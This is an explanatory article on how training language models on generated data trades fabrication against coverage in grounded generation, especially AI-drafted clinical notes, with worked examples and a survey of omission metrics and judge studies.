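# Training on generated data to reduce hallucination: fabrication against coverage in grounded generation

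## Fabrication, coverage and how one can be traded for the other

Grounded generation is the task of writing a text from a given source so that the source supports everything the text states. A language model does this when it summarises a report, answers a question from passages retrieved by a search, or describes a photograph. In medicine, the usual case is writing a consultation note. Speech recognition transcribes a recording of the doctor and patient, and a language model drafts the note using the transcript as its source. The doctor then corrects, signs and files the note. The next doctor who opens the record will probably read the note without seeing the transcript.

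Suppose a patient says she took ibuprofen for her knee until it upset her stomach last week, and nobody mentions chest pain. A draft with the line "denies chest pain" states something the transcript does not support. A draft that says she still takes ibuprofen contradicts the transcript. A draft that leaves out the upset stomach may be accurate in every line and still lead to another prescription for the same drug.

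A common way to reduce unsupported statements is to train the model further on text that a model has written, edited or scored. Their number often falls afterwards, but this can be because the model follows the transcript more closely or only because it writes fewer statements overall, and an error count alone does not show which.

### The terms

A claim is one statement in a text, small enough for a reader to judge whether the source supports it. "Started amoxicillin 500 mg for sinusitis" contains three claims, one each for the drug, the dose and the reason. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a claim that the source does not support. If neither speaker mentions diabetes, a note that lists it contains a fabrication even if the patient has diabetes. A contradiction is a fabrication that the source shows to be false, and some studies count it separately. An omission is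 a fact in the source that the text should have included but did not. Transcripts include small talk about things like parking and weather, so somebody has to decide which facts matter before anybody can count omissions.

Two ratios follow:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\text{claims in the text that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the text}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant facts that the text states}}{\text{all relevant facts in the source}}$$

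The support rate is also called precision or faithfulness, and coverage is also called recall or completeness. The denominator of the support rate is the number of claims the model writes, so a model can raise its rate by leaving out doubtful claims. The denominator of coverage is fixed by the source. An empty note contains no claims, so its support rate is zero divided by zero, which some evaluations score as perfect.

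The support rate is also easier to measure than coverage. It requires only the text, the source and a support checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim or sentence. Measuring coverage requires a list of the facts that belong in the text, and automated methods of making that list introduce errors. If a checker was used to train a model, its later scores for that model may be unreliable, so careful studies evaluate with a held-out checker, one that was not used in training.

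### Four pieces of training vocabulary

Generated data are training examples that a model wrote, edited or scored, and that model may be the one being trained. A developer might use a large model to invent consultations with matching notes, to remove unsupported lines from notes that doctors wrote, or to grade a smaller model's drafts. Generated data are attractive because real examples are hard to get, since consultations are private and good notes take doctors time to write.

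Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce target texts. For each source, it raises the probability of the target note token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model learns whatever patterns the targets have, including their length. If the cleaned notes contain eleven claims instead of the original eighteen, the model learns to write roughly eleven.

A preference pair consists of two texts for one source, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without building a separate model to score texts. Write $x$ for the source, $y_w$ for the better text, $y_l$ for the worse one, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy from before training. DPO minimises

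$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the better text over the worse one by more than the frozen copy did. Every systematic difference between the two texts pushes in that direction. If the better one is usually shorter, the pairs teach brevity along with accuracy.

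Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and is trained to make those with a higher score, or reward, more likely. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of the outputs that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. Training can worsen any quality the reward doesn't measure, so the exact form of the reward matters a great deal in experiments that use GRPO.

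Developers often chain these methods. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used SFT on generated answers with a confidence score for every claim, then DPO, then GRPO. The two texts in each of their preference pairs make the same claims and differ only in the stated confidence and the reasoning behind it, so the pairs cannot reward dropping a claim. The share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on a biography-writing test, and they report recall close to the original model's on a separate benchmark. Their model answers from memory with no source supplied, so the result applies to clinical notes only by analogy.

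### One consultation, three notes

Suppose a consultation contains 20 facts worth recording and, for simplicity, that each supported claim in a note states a different one. A base model writes a note. Two developers then train the model on generated data in different ways, producing models A and B.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Fabrications | Support rate | Facts omitted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
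| Base | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | 5 | 75% |
| A | 11 | 10 | 1 | 91% | 10 | 50% |
| B | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% | 5 | 75% |

Both developers can report that fabrications fell by two thirds, from three to one. Model B removed two unsupported claims and changed nothing else, while Model A removed two unsupported claims and five supported ones. Only coverage clearly shows this difference, because the fabrication counts are identical and the gap in support rate, 91% for Model A against 94% for Model B, would be hard to detect in a modest sample of notes.

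A doctor reading a draft is more likely to notice a statement that looks wrong than a fact that is missing, because nothing in the text marks the omission. With Model A, the doctor has two fewer corrections to make but five more facts to supply from memory.

Real notes break the simplifying assumption in two ways. A note can state the same fact twice, or it can include supported trivia ("the patient attended today") that isn't on the list. Both add supported claims without adding coverage, so a padded note can have an excellent support rate and poor coverage.

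### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The simplest way for a model to end up like A is to apply a threshold. Suppose a writer has ten candidate claims for a note and a calibrated probability that the transcript supports each one: .99, .98, .97, .95, .90, .85, .70, .60, .40 and .30. These add up to 7.64, so a note with all ten claims contains on average that many supported claims and 2.36 fabrications. Now suppose the writer drops every claim at or below some cut-off.

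| Claims kept | Expected supported | Expected fabrications | Expected support rate | Supported claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.64 | 2.36 | 76% | none |
| Above .5 (eight) | 6.94 | 1.06 | 87% | 9% |
| Above .8 (six) | 5.64 | 0.36 | 94% | 26% |
| Above .9 (four) | 3.89 | 0.11 | 97% | 49% |

Setting the cut-off at .8 reduces expected fabrications by 85%, from 2.36 to 0.36, but also removes 26% of the expected supported claims. Each row of the table is a point on a trade-off curve, which gives the best coverage a system can reach at each level of support. Changing the cut-off moves the writer to a different point on this curve without adding any information about the consultation.

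The number of supported claims lost per fabrication avoided also rises as more claims are cut. Going from ten claims to eight removes 1.30 expected fabrications and 0.70 supported claims, a trade most doctors would accept. Going from six to four removes another 0.25 expected fabrications and 1.75 supported claims, or seven supported claims for every fabrication avoided.

Where to stop depends on how harmful a fabrication is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for exam-style questions that also applies to claims. A correct answer scores one point, silence scores zero, and an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore suits a reader for whom one fabrication does as much harm as four supported claims do good. A training reward can also set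 a cut-off implicitly. Liu and Wang deduct 0.6 points for each claim and add one point if it is correct, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be right.

A writer who judges support better does something else. Suppose the writer goes back to the transcript over the four doubtful claims, and their probabilities change from .70, .60, .40 and .30 to .97, .95, .05 and .03. The total is 2.00 before and after, so the transcript supports as many of these claims as the writer expected; the writer now knows which. The same cut-off of .8 keeps eight claims, with 7.56 expected to be supported and 0.44 fabricated. The support rate is about 94%, as it was with six claims, but the loss of supported claims shrinks from 26% to 1%. This writer has shifted the curve. (Coverage can also rise if the writer spots facts that were never among the ten candidates,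 which no filter can do.)

Both movements occur in real systems. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on image description, plots the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture against the share of real objects that the description names. Increasing the weight on a hallucination score moves the model along its curve, so it names fewer invented objects but also fewer real ones. Raising a second search setting, k, brings the whole curve closer to the ideal.

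Filtering alone can remove most of the claims in a model's answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split answers based on retrieved passages into claims, scored each claim, and deleted those below a cut-off. They calibrated the cut-off so that 95% of answers should contain no unsupported claim. Across two models and three question sets, the share of fully supported answers rose from 56–76% to 96–97%, but only 4–31% of the claims remained. Roughly half to nine tenths of the answers were left empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported. The experiment is small, with 60 questions per set, and the score is a weak measure of support. It is based on how closely a claim and the question resemble a passage, so a claim that a patient takes a drug and a claim that she stopped it would probably score much alike. A better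 measure of support should keep far more claims at the same target.

Stronger models also lose correct answers when they are made to fabricate less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four models on 4,326 factual questions, with no source supplied. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and the share of correct ones fell from 71% to 61%. The share of correct answers also fell from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. The difficulty is partly that models lack the accurate probabilities assumed in the worked example. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without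 the consistency check, so a model that never answered would have beaten them.

### What the theory of language generation proves

A series of theorems since 2024 concerns what sounds like the same trade, between validity (never producing wrong output) and breadth (producing the full range of right output). *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models generation as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from a countable list of candidates, each an infinite set of strings, and reveals the strings of $K$ one by one in any order. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The algorithm wins if, from some finite step onward, every string it produces belongs to $K$.

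Gold and Angluin had earlier shown that no algorithm can, in general, work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can nevertheless win the generation game for every countable list. Their algorithm makes errors early on because it generates from too broad a set of strings. It keeps moving to smaller sets that are more certain to lie in $K$, so its output becomes valid but may end up covering only a very small part of $K$.

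*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that the narrowness is unavoidable for most interesting collections. If no algorithm can identify the languages in a collection from examples, then no generator that writes token by token can be valid and also cover every unseen string of $K$. The proof works by contradiction: if a generator's possible outputs matched $K$ exactly, one could identify $K$ by testing which strings the generator can produce, but the assumption rules out identifying $K$. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extends the result to all the formal definitions of breadth in the earlier work it builds on.

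Weaker definitions of breadth reduce the conflict. One such definition puts the strings of $K$ in a fixed order and measures the share of them that the generator eventually produces. For every countable list of languages, some valid generator can guarantee a share of one half. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can always present the other half first. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, study a stricter measure that requires coverage in every sufficiently large region, so high coverage in one region cannot make up for a gap in another. Under that measure, the best guarantee for some languages is zero.

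Tolerating errors does not always increase breadth, either. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm keep making errors forever at a limited rate, and they construct a collection for which no error rate, however high, raises the guaranteed breadth above zero. The collection is uncountable and unlike any language people speak, but it shows that a model that invents more does not necessarily cover more.

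Kalai and colleagues (2025) take a statistical route and get a bound for models fresh from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements and random errors half and half, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

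where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model that cannot tell valid from invalid will produce invalid statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound leaves a way out, and Kalai and colleagues point to it themselves: a model that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors at all. It also covers very little.

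These results don't settle what happens when the source is available. In the game, the algorithm sees examples of $K$ but can never check whether a given string belongs to it, and this restriction makes the problem hard. An algorithm that could check would go through all strings in order, output those in $K$, and achieve perfect validity and full breadth. A model given a transcript is much closer to that position, since the transcript is finite and anyone can compare a claim with it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a related result that validity and breadth become compatible for every countable collection once the learner also sees examples of strings outside $K$.

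The theorems also concern a different kind of breadth, the whole range of things a generator could ever produce, whereas coverage concerns the twenty facts in one consultation. A model could reach 100% support and 100% coverage of those facts by copying out the transcript, though the note would be as long as the conversation. The theorems therefore don't imply that a note-writing model must give up coverage for support. It gives up coverage because it makes mistakes in reading the transcript, because a note has to be short, or because its training rewarded leaving facts out.

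But imperfect reading is a real limit. A version of the statistical bound covers models that answer prompts, and a prompt can include a transcript. If the model sorts supported claims from unsupported ones perfectly, the bound rules out nothing. If it doesn't, it makes errors even when the prompt contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and found one. This shifted the curve, because R1 improved by reading more accurately rather than by being more cautious.

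### An early clinical comparison

One of the first hints that the trade occurs with medical records came from an Irish hospital. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024) had three systems summarise the notes of six intensive-care stays. Clinicians had first listed the events that each summary should mention, between 7 and 22 per stay. GPT-4, used through its API, captured 41.5% of the events on average, ChatGPT 19.2% and Llama 2 16.5%. The evaluators found four fabrications, all minor and all in GPT-4's summaries. Urquhart and colleagues explain that the other two systems had none because they made fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

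That is plausible, but six stays are weak evidence, and the investigators had picked the best of three runs from each system before the evaluators saw anything. The two systems with no fabrications also scored lower for accuracy, at 1.8 and 1.3 on a five-point scale against GPT-4's 2.3, although the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's summaries were almost as long as GPT-4's, averaging about 450 words against about 510, but they included fewer than half as many of the listed events, so length is a poor measure of coverage.

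Comparing different models has a deeper weakness, because each model has its own trade-off curve between fabrication and omission. A model that reads its source better can fabricate less and omit less than a worse one, even if each faces a steep trade-off. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) found no trade-off between models when it compared six video-captioning models. Omission rates and factual-error rates correlated at −0.02 with one error-detection method and +0.71 with another, whereas a trade-off between models would have produced a clearly negative correlation. In four of the six models, captions that left something out were also more likely to contain a factual error.

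The same study describes how looking only at rejected captions produces a negative correlation between omissions and factual errors, whether or not the two trade off. Among those captions, the correlation was −0.52. A rejected caption must have something wrong with it, so one without a factual error is likely to have an omission, and vice versa. Anyone who studies only the clinical notes that doctors sent back for correction would find the same thing.

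## Measuring what a text leaves out

A reader can point to a fabrication in the note but not to an omission. To find an omission, someone has to list what the note should contain and check each item against the note, then decide how much each missing item matters. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) treats fabrications as objective errors and omissions as "matters of judgment".

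The comparison itself is difficult because several claims can jointly cover one fact, as *LongRecall* (2025) describes. For example, "takes 5 mg each morning" and "takes 5 mg each evening" together cover "takes 10 mg a day". A note with 20 claims has about a million possible combinations, so no checker tests them all.

The main measures differ mostly in where the list comes from. An invented consultation illustrates the differences. A man tells his doctor that he has coughed for three weeks, has twice brought up blood and has lost 5 kg. He has smoked for 30 years, has no fever, and once had a rash after taking penicillin. The doctor orders a chest X-ray for this week and asks him to come back in two weeks. In passing, the man mentions that he is married, drives a bus and has two grown-up children. The doctor's own note records the first eight facts and leaves out the three personal ones.

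Two models draft a note from the transcript. The padded draft has eight claims: the cough, the smoking, the absence of fever, the X-ray, the return visit, the marriage, the bus and the children. The short draft has five: the cough, the blood, the weight loss, the smoking and the X-ray. The transcript supports every claim in both drafts. Each draft contains five of the doctor's eight facts, and neither mentions penicillin. The short draft is clearly better, because blood and weight loss in a long-term smoker suggest lung cancer.

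### A doctor's note as the list

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, take the list from a note that a doctor wrote for the same consultation. GPT-4 splits the doctor's note $y$ into a list of claims $L_y$ and the generated note $y'$ into a list $L_{y'}$. An evaluator model then decides which claims each note entails:

$$\text{claim recall} = \frac{1}{|L_y|}\sum_{l \in L_y} \mathbb{1}[y' \Rightarrow l] \qquad \text{claim precision} = \frac{1}{|L_{y'}|}\sum_{l \in L_{y'}} \mathbb{1}[y \Rightarrow l]$$

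Both drafts have a claim recall of 5/8, or 62.5%. Claim precision is 62.5% for the padded draft and 100% for the short one. Claim precision differs from the support rate because it compares the draft with the doctor's note, not the transcript. Xie and colleagues intend it to measure conciseness, assuming that the doctor wrote down only what matters. They measure support separately with citation recall, the share of sentences that the cited transcript lines fully support.

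A poor note can get good claim recall because every claim counts equally. Replacing the blood with the return visit leaves the score unchanged. The doctor's note can also be wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a model compare doctors' notes with their transcripts in two public collections, ACI-Bench and PriMock57. Xie and colleagues tested note writing on ACI-Bench. The 45 ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1 material discrepancies each, and the 53 PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7. Over half of all discrepancies, minor ones included, were missing facts. These counts are probably high because the standard was strict and PriMock57 notes are terse by design. Still, DocLens doesn't penalize a model for omitting a fact that the doctor also left out, and it lowers claim precision when the model includes a fact the doctor left out.

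Medical experts broadly agreed with claim recall when GPT-4 did the matching. For the physical examination section, claim recall correlated with the experts' completeness scores at 0.79, compared with 0.33 for a standard measure of word overlap. For the assessment and plan, the correlations were 0.73 and −0.39. The experts scored only pairs of notes that the two measures ranked differently, which exaggerates the contrast. They also worked from the doctor's note and its list of claims, so the study tests the matching but provides little evidence about whether the list was right.

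The matching depends heavily on the evaluator. In one example, the doctor's note had three claims about an examination, and a draft fully covered only one. It left out that a heart murmur was unchanged and that the abdomen had no masses. Recall was 33% according to both GPT-4 and human judgement, but 100% according to Mistral, a smaller open model. An evaluator that lenient would miss the partial losses that training for brevity tends to cause.

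### Weighing facts by the diagnosis

MED-OMIT needs no doctor's note, because it takes its list from the conversation. It covers only the part of a note that records the patient's history. Doctors use that part to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and MED-OMIT weighs each fact by its bearing on such a list. A language model does the work:

1. It reads the conversation and names up to ten possible diagnoses.
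2. It lists the facts in the conversation.
3. It marks each fact as present in the note or omitted. A partial loss counts as an omission, so a note with "pain" in place of "severe pain" omits a fact.
4. It grades each fact as critical, important or other. Omitting it costs 1, 0.5 or 0.1 points respectively.
5. It groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis, and divides each group by the bodily process the facts point to. A fact in a subgroup $S$ gets a uniqueness score of $1/|S|$.

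The cost of an omitted fact $f$ is the larger of its importance $i_f$ and its highest uniqueness score $u_f$, and the note's total is the sum over everything it omits:

$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omissions}} \max(i_f,\, u_f^0, \dots, u_f^k)$$

Accounting for uniqueness gives more weight to unusual details. Fever, chills and headache all point to inflammation, so a doctor who isn't told about one of them can still suspect inflammation. But if the only sign of a Listeria infection is that the patient ate iceberg lettuce, the lettuce is alone in its subgroup, and a text that omits it loses a full point, however unlikely the infection is.

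Schumacher and colleagues give the example of Stephanie, a 49-year-old with fatigue and dizziness. GPT-4's summary of her history omitted five facts, for a total penalty of 1.8 points. The penalty was 1 point for her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness. The penalty for omitting the absence of breathlessness looks low, because Stephanie has heart failure and had been eating salty food, and breathlessness is one of the main signs that heart failure is getting worse.

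For the man with the cough, suppose the model grades the blood as critical, the weight loss and the absence of fever as important, and everything else as other. Suppose also that the weight loss and the absence of fever are each the only fact in their subgroup, which raises the penalty for omitting either to 1. The padded draft omits the blood, the weight loss and the rash, so it scores 2.1. The short draft omits the absence of fever, the rash and the three personal facts, so it scores 1.4. Lower is better, so MED-OMIT correctly ranks the short draft above the padded one.

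The individual weights are less convincing. Omitting the penicillin rash carries a penalty of only 0.1 because the rash doesn't help identify the cause of a cough, yet a later doctor who prescribes amoxicillin needs to know about it. The penalty for omitting the marriage, the bus and the children is three times as large. MED-OMIT also has no term for length or fabrication, so a model could copy the whole history, add an invented case of tuberculosis in the family, and still get the best possible score of zero.

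Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with MED-OMIT on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and on 89% of its importance grades. They saw precomputed answers to most of the questions and could change them, which probably raised agreement.

Weighting omitted facts by importance hardly affects the comparison between models. GPT-4 omitted 3.7 facts per summary with a total weight of 2.4, and Claude 3 Haiku omitted 7.2 with a total weight of 4.6. The average weight per omitted fact was about 0.65 for both, and between 0.62 and 0.66 for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3.1 models, so the facts each model left out were about equally important on average. A model trained to drop doubtful claims might not follow that pattern, so a study of such a model should report both the count and the total weight.

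### Counting claims without a list

Studies of long answers to open questions often have no list at all. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) use a model to extract the claims in an answer and check each one against web search results. If the search results support $S$ of the $T$ claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

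Here $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. Adding a few models that write long answers can therefore raise $K$ and lower the recall of the other models.

With $K = 8$ and the transcript as evidence, the padded draft has $P = 1$ and $R_8 = 1$, so its $F_1@8$ is 1. The short draft has $P = 1$ and $R_8 = 5/8$, so its $F_1@8$ is 0.77.

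| Measure | Padded draft | Short draft | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rate | 100% | 100% | tie |
| Claim recall | 62.5% | 62.5% | tie |
| Claim precision | 62.5% | 100% | short |
| MED-OMIT weight (lower is better) | 2.1 | 1.4 | short |
| $F_1@8$ | 1.00 | 0.77 | padded |

$F_1@K$ scores the worse draft higher because it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they state. This also happens in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods of training models to be more factual. After training with one of them, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the source of evidence, the judging model or $K$ affected the scores more than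 any training method did.

How a program splits sentences into claims also matters. Song and colleagues give an example in which an older extractor turned one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Four supported claims like these would fill half of the padded draft's quota.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops $R_K$ on the grounds that one constant cannot represent how many claims each question calls for, and reports $S$ directly. That avoids an arbitrary target but still counts trivia. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call a fixed target "inherently brittle" and build a list of facts from documents that a search retrieves for the question. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for how central it is to the topic ($s$). The weight of a fact and the resulting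 recall are

$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4} \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the facts covered}}{\text{total weight of all facts on the list}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. A fact with the lowest rating on both has a weight of zero, so padding with trivia gains nothing.

The quality of this list depends on the search. Jafari and colleagues tested six models, and the best had only 14% of its biography claims supported. Far more of the remaining claims lacked support than contradicted the evidence, so the retrieved passages probably left out many true facts. A list built from those passages would have the same gaps.

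When the source is structured data, all the relevant facts can be listed. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses such data in 7,253 cases from Formula 1 racing and in a second test on weather. The ranking of models by support rate alone reversed when coverage was also counted.

### Whether a judge notices a missing fact

Making a list for every consultation is expensive, so developers often give the transcript and the note to a language model, called a judge, and ask it to find problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice omissions. They did the work at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods that performed best. They released the test set, the prompts and the judgements.

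Fox and colleagues needed notes that were certain to be missing one known fact. For each consultation, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and the list then went through three further model checks. On 27 scripted consultations whose human authors had written their own lists, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts. However, it listed 42 required facts per consultation, compared with the authors' 24. A further pass therefore kept only the facts whose absence would make a competent clinician call the note deficient. Fox and colleagues then corrected each consultation's note against its list and deleted one fact from copies of the corrected note.

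Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models from two families accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. In most of the failures, the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The final evaluation set had 293 notes with an omission. Of these, 150 kept nothing of the omitted fact, 86 kept a fragment, and 57 still stated it in full somewhere else. For comparison, there were 202 notes with one added or altered statement and 112 clean notes.

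Each missing fact also needed a severity grade. When two models graded the same details without instructions, they agreed barely more often than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric. Under the rubric, a fact is critical if the next clinician would plausibly act differently without it or if its loss removes a safeguard, such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if its loss only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise.

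Fox and colleagues tried eight basic judges, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. The paired score in the table below is the share of cases in which the judge rated the faulty note below its clean version, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. A developer checking a real note has no clean version to compare it with, so the last two columns matter more in practice.

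| Judge | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
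| Optimised prompt with room to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

All eight basic judges detected added or altered statements well (0.79 to 0.94) but omissions poorly (0.50 to 0.63). Telling the judge to look for missing facts made it flag more notes of every kind, including clean ones. Voting and automatic prompt rewriting also failed to produce a usable detector when the judge had no room to reason. Fox and colleagues attribute the poor results on omissions to the way a judge looks for text to cite as evidence, which an omission does not provide.

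DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found much the same with medical chatbot answers. They measured how well judges separated answers that clinicians considered complete from incomplete ones. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset and from 0.50 to 0.66 on another, where 0.5 is chance, and a model with extra biomedical training did no better than a general one. A training method that relied on such a judge to penalise omissions would get almost no signal.

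Replacing the open question with a series of closed ones helped. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists the facts from the transcript alone, an audit removes weak items and grades the rest, and a checker decides for each fact whether the note contains it. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent and identifies the missing fact. It caught 72 of the 293 notes with an omission, and 60 of the 151 whose missing fact was critical, while flagging 3 of the 112 clean notes.

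Giving the judge the list accounts for less than a third of the improvement. In a smaller set of notes that Fox and colleagues held back for testing, a basic judge's paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the list but still asked for one overall score. The score rose to 0.79 when the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact.

How one combines the verdicts matters just as much. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of the held-back notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Average coverage can still reveal a model that drops half its facts, but it is poorly suited to detecting one that occasionally drops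 an allergy.

The rule works only because it ignores most omissions. When Fox and colleagues extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the share of clean notes flagged also rose, to 35.7%, because good notes routinely omit such facts.

The optimised prompt in the last row of the table uses a similar procedure in a single call. It instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one, and it began to work once the judge could reason before answering. It catches more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it produces only a score, without identifying what is missing.

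The pipeline is weak at detecting added or altered statements, with a paired score of only 0.66, because an invented claim does not reduce coverage. Measuring coverage this way therefore also requires a support checker, which tests whether the source supports each claim.

Both methods fail when the note states the deleted fact again somewhere else. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the optimised prompt flagged 4, which is about its false-alarm rate. In one case, the examination section no longer records a critical finding but the doctor's impression still cites it, and no method in the study flagged the note. By a plain measure of coverage, such a fact isn't missing, because the note still states it. But Fox and colleagues report that in 55 of 61 such notes the remaining statement is under a different heading, so a clinician who looks in the usual place won't find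 it. Checking coverage section by section might catch these cases, but they have not tested this.

The rates may make the pipeline look better than it is, because it resembles the procedure that built the test and the same model extracted the facts in both. However, a cruder fact-by-fact method with its own prompts and a different extraction model had a paired score of 0.82 on omissions. The pipeline and the best basic judge disagreed on 35 of the held-back notes. A physician reviewed ten of these and agreed with the pipeline on all ten, though the physician is an author of the study. Nobody outside the group has checked whether clinicians would call the deleted facts documentation failures.

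The rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial products, from their census of AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one. The optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out facts throughout, so a threshold set on nearly complete notes produces far too many flags.

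### Which lists are independent of the model

A list can show whether training reduced a model's coverage only if the training did not influence the list. The target $K$ most clearly fails this condition, because it comes from the outputs of the models being compared. If all of those models learn to write less, $K$ falls and recall can stay the same.

If the same model writes the notes and the list of facts used to check them, it may well overlook the same remark in both, and the omission isn't counted. In the MED-OMIT study, GPT-4 produced both the best summaries and the lists used to score them. Using a list from a different family of models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Lists built from retrieved passages have a similar flaw if the model also answers from those passages, because a fact that the search missed is absent from both the answer and the list.

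A list of facts chosen by clinicians is independent of the system at first but can stop being so. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, scored summaries of newborns' hospital stays against 72 fields that clinicians had chosen. The system's summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the doctors' summaries scored 0.67. But the developers had revised the system's prompts 15 times using feedback about omissions, while the doctors had written their summaries as part of their ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini also scored the system's summaries, which it had written itself. The result shows that the system learned to fill in the fields, but it is little evidence of how well the system covers facts outside them.

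A doctor's note is likewise independent of a model that never trained on it. But a developer who uses DocLens claim recall as a training reward, as one later experiment does, needs a different list of claims for the final evaluation. New consultations aren't enough if the same model splits the notes into claims and judges the matches, because the trained model may have learned what that judge accepts.

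The safest lists come from people or data with no connection to the training. Examples include race data, weather records, and the objects that people labelled by hand in the pictures of AMBER, a test of image descriptions. For consultations, the nearest equivalent is a list that clinicians write from the transcript before anyone sees a generated note. Even careful authors miss things. Fox and colleagues compared the human lists for their 30 scripted consultations with lists a model had extracted, and found 13 important facts missing from the human lists.

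## How the reviewer's standard changes error counts in clinical notes

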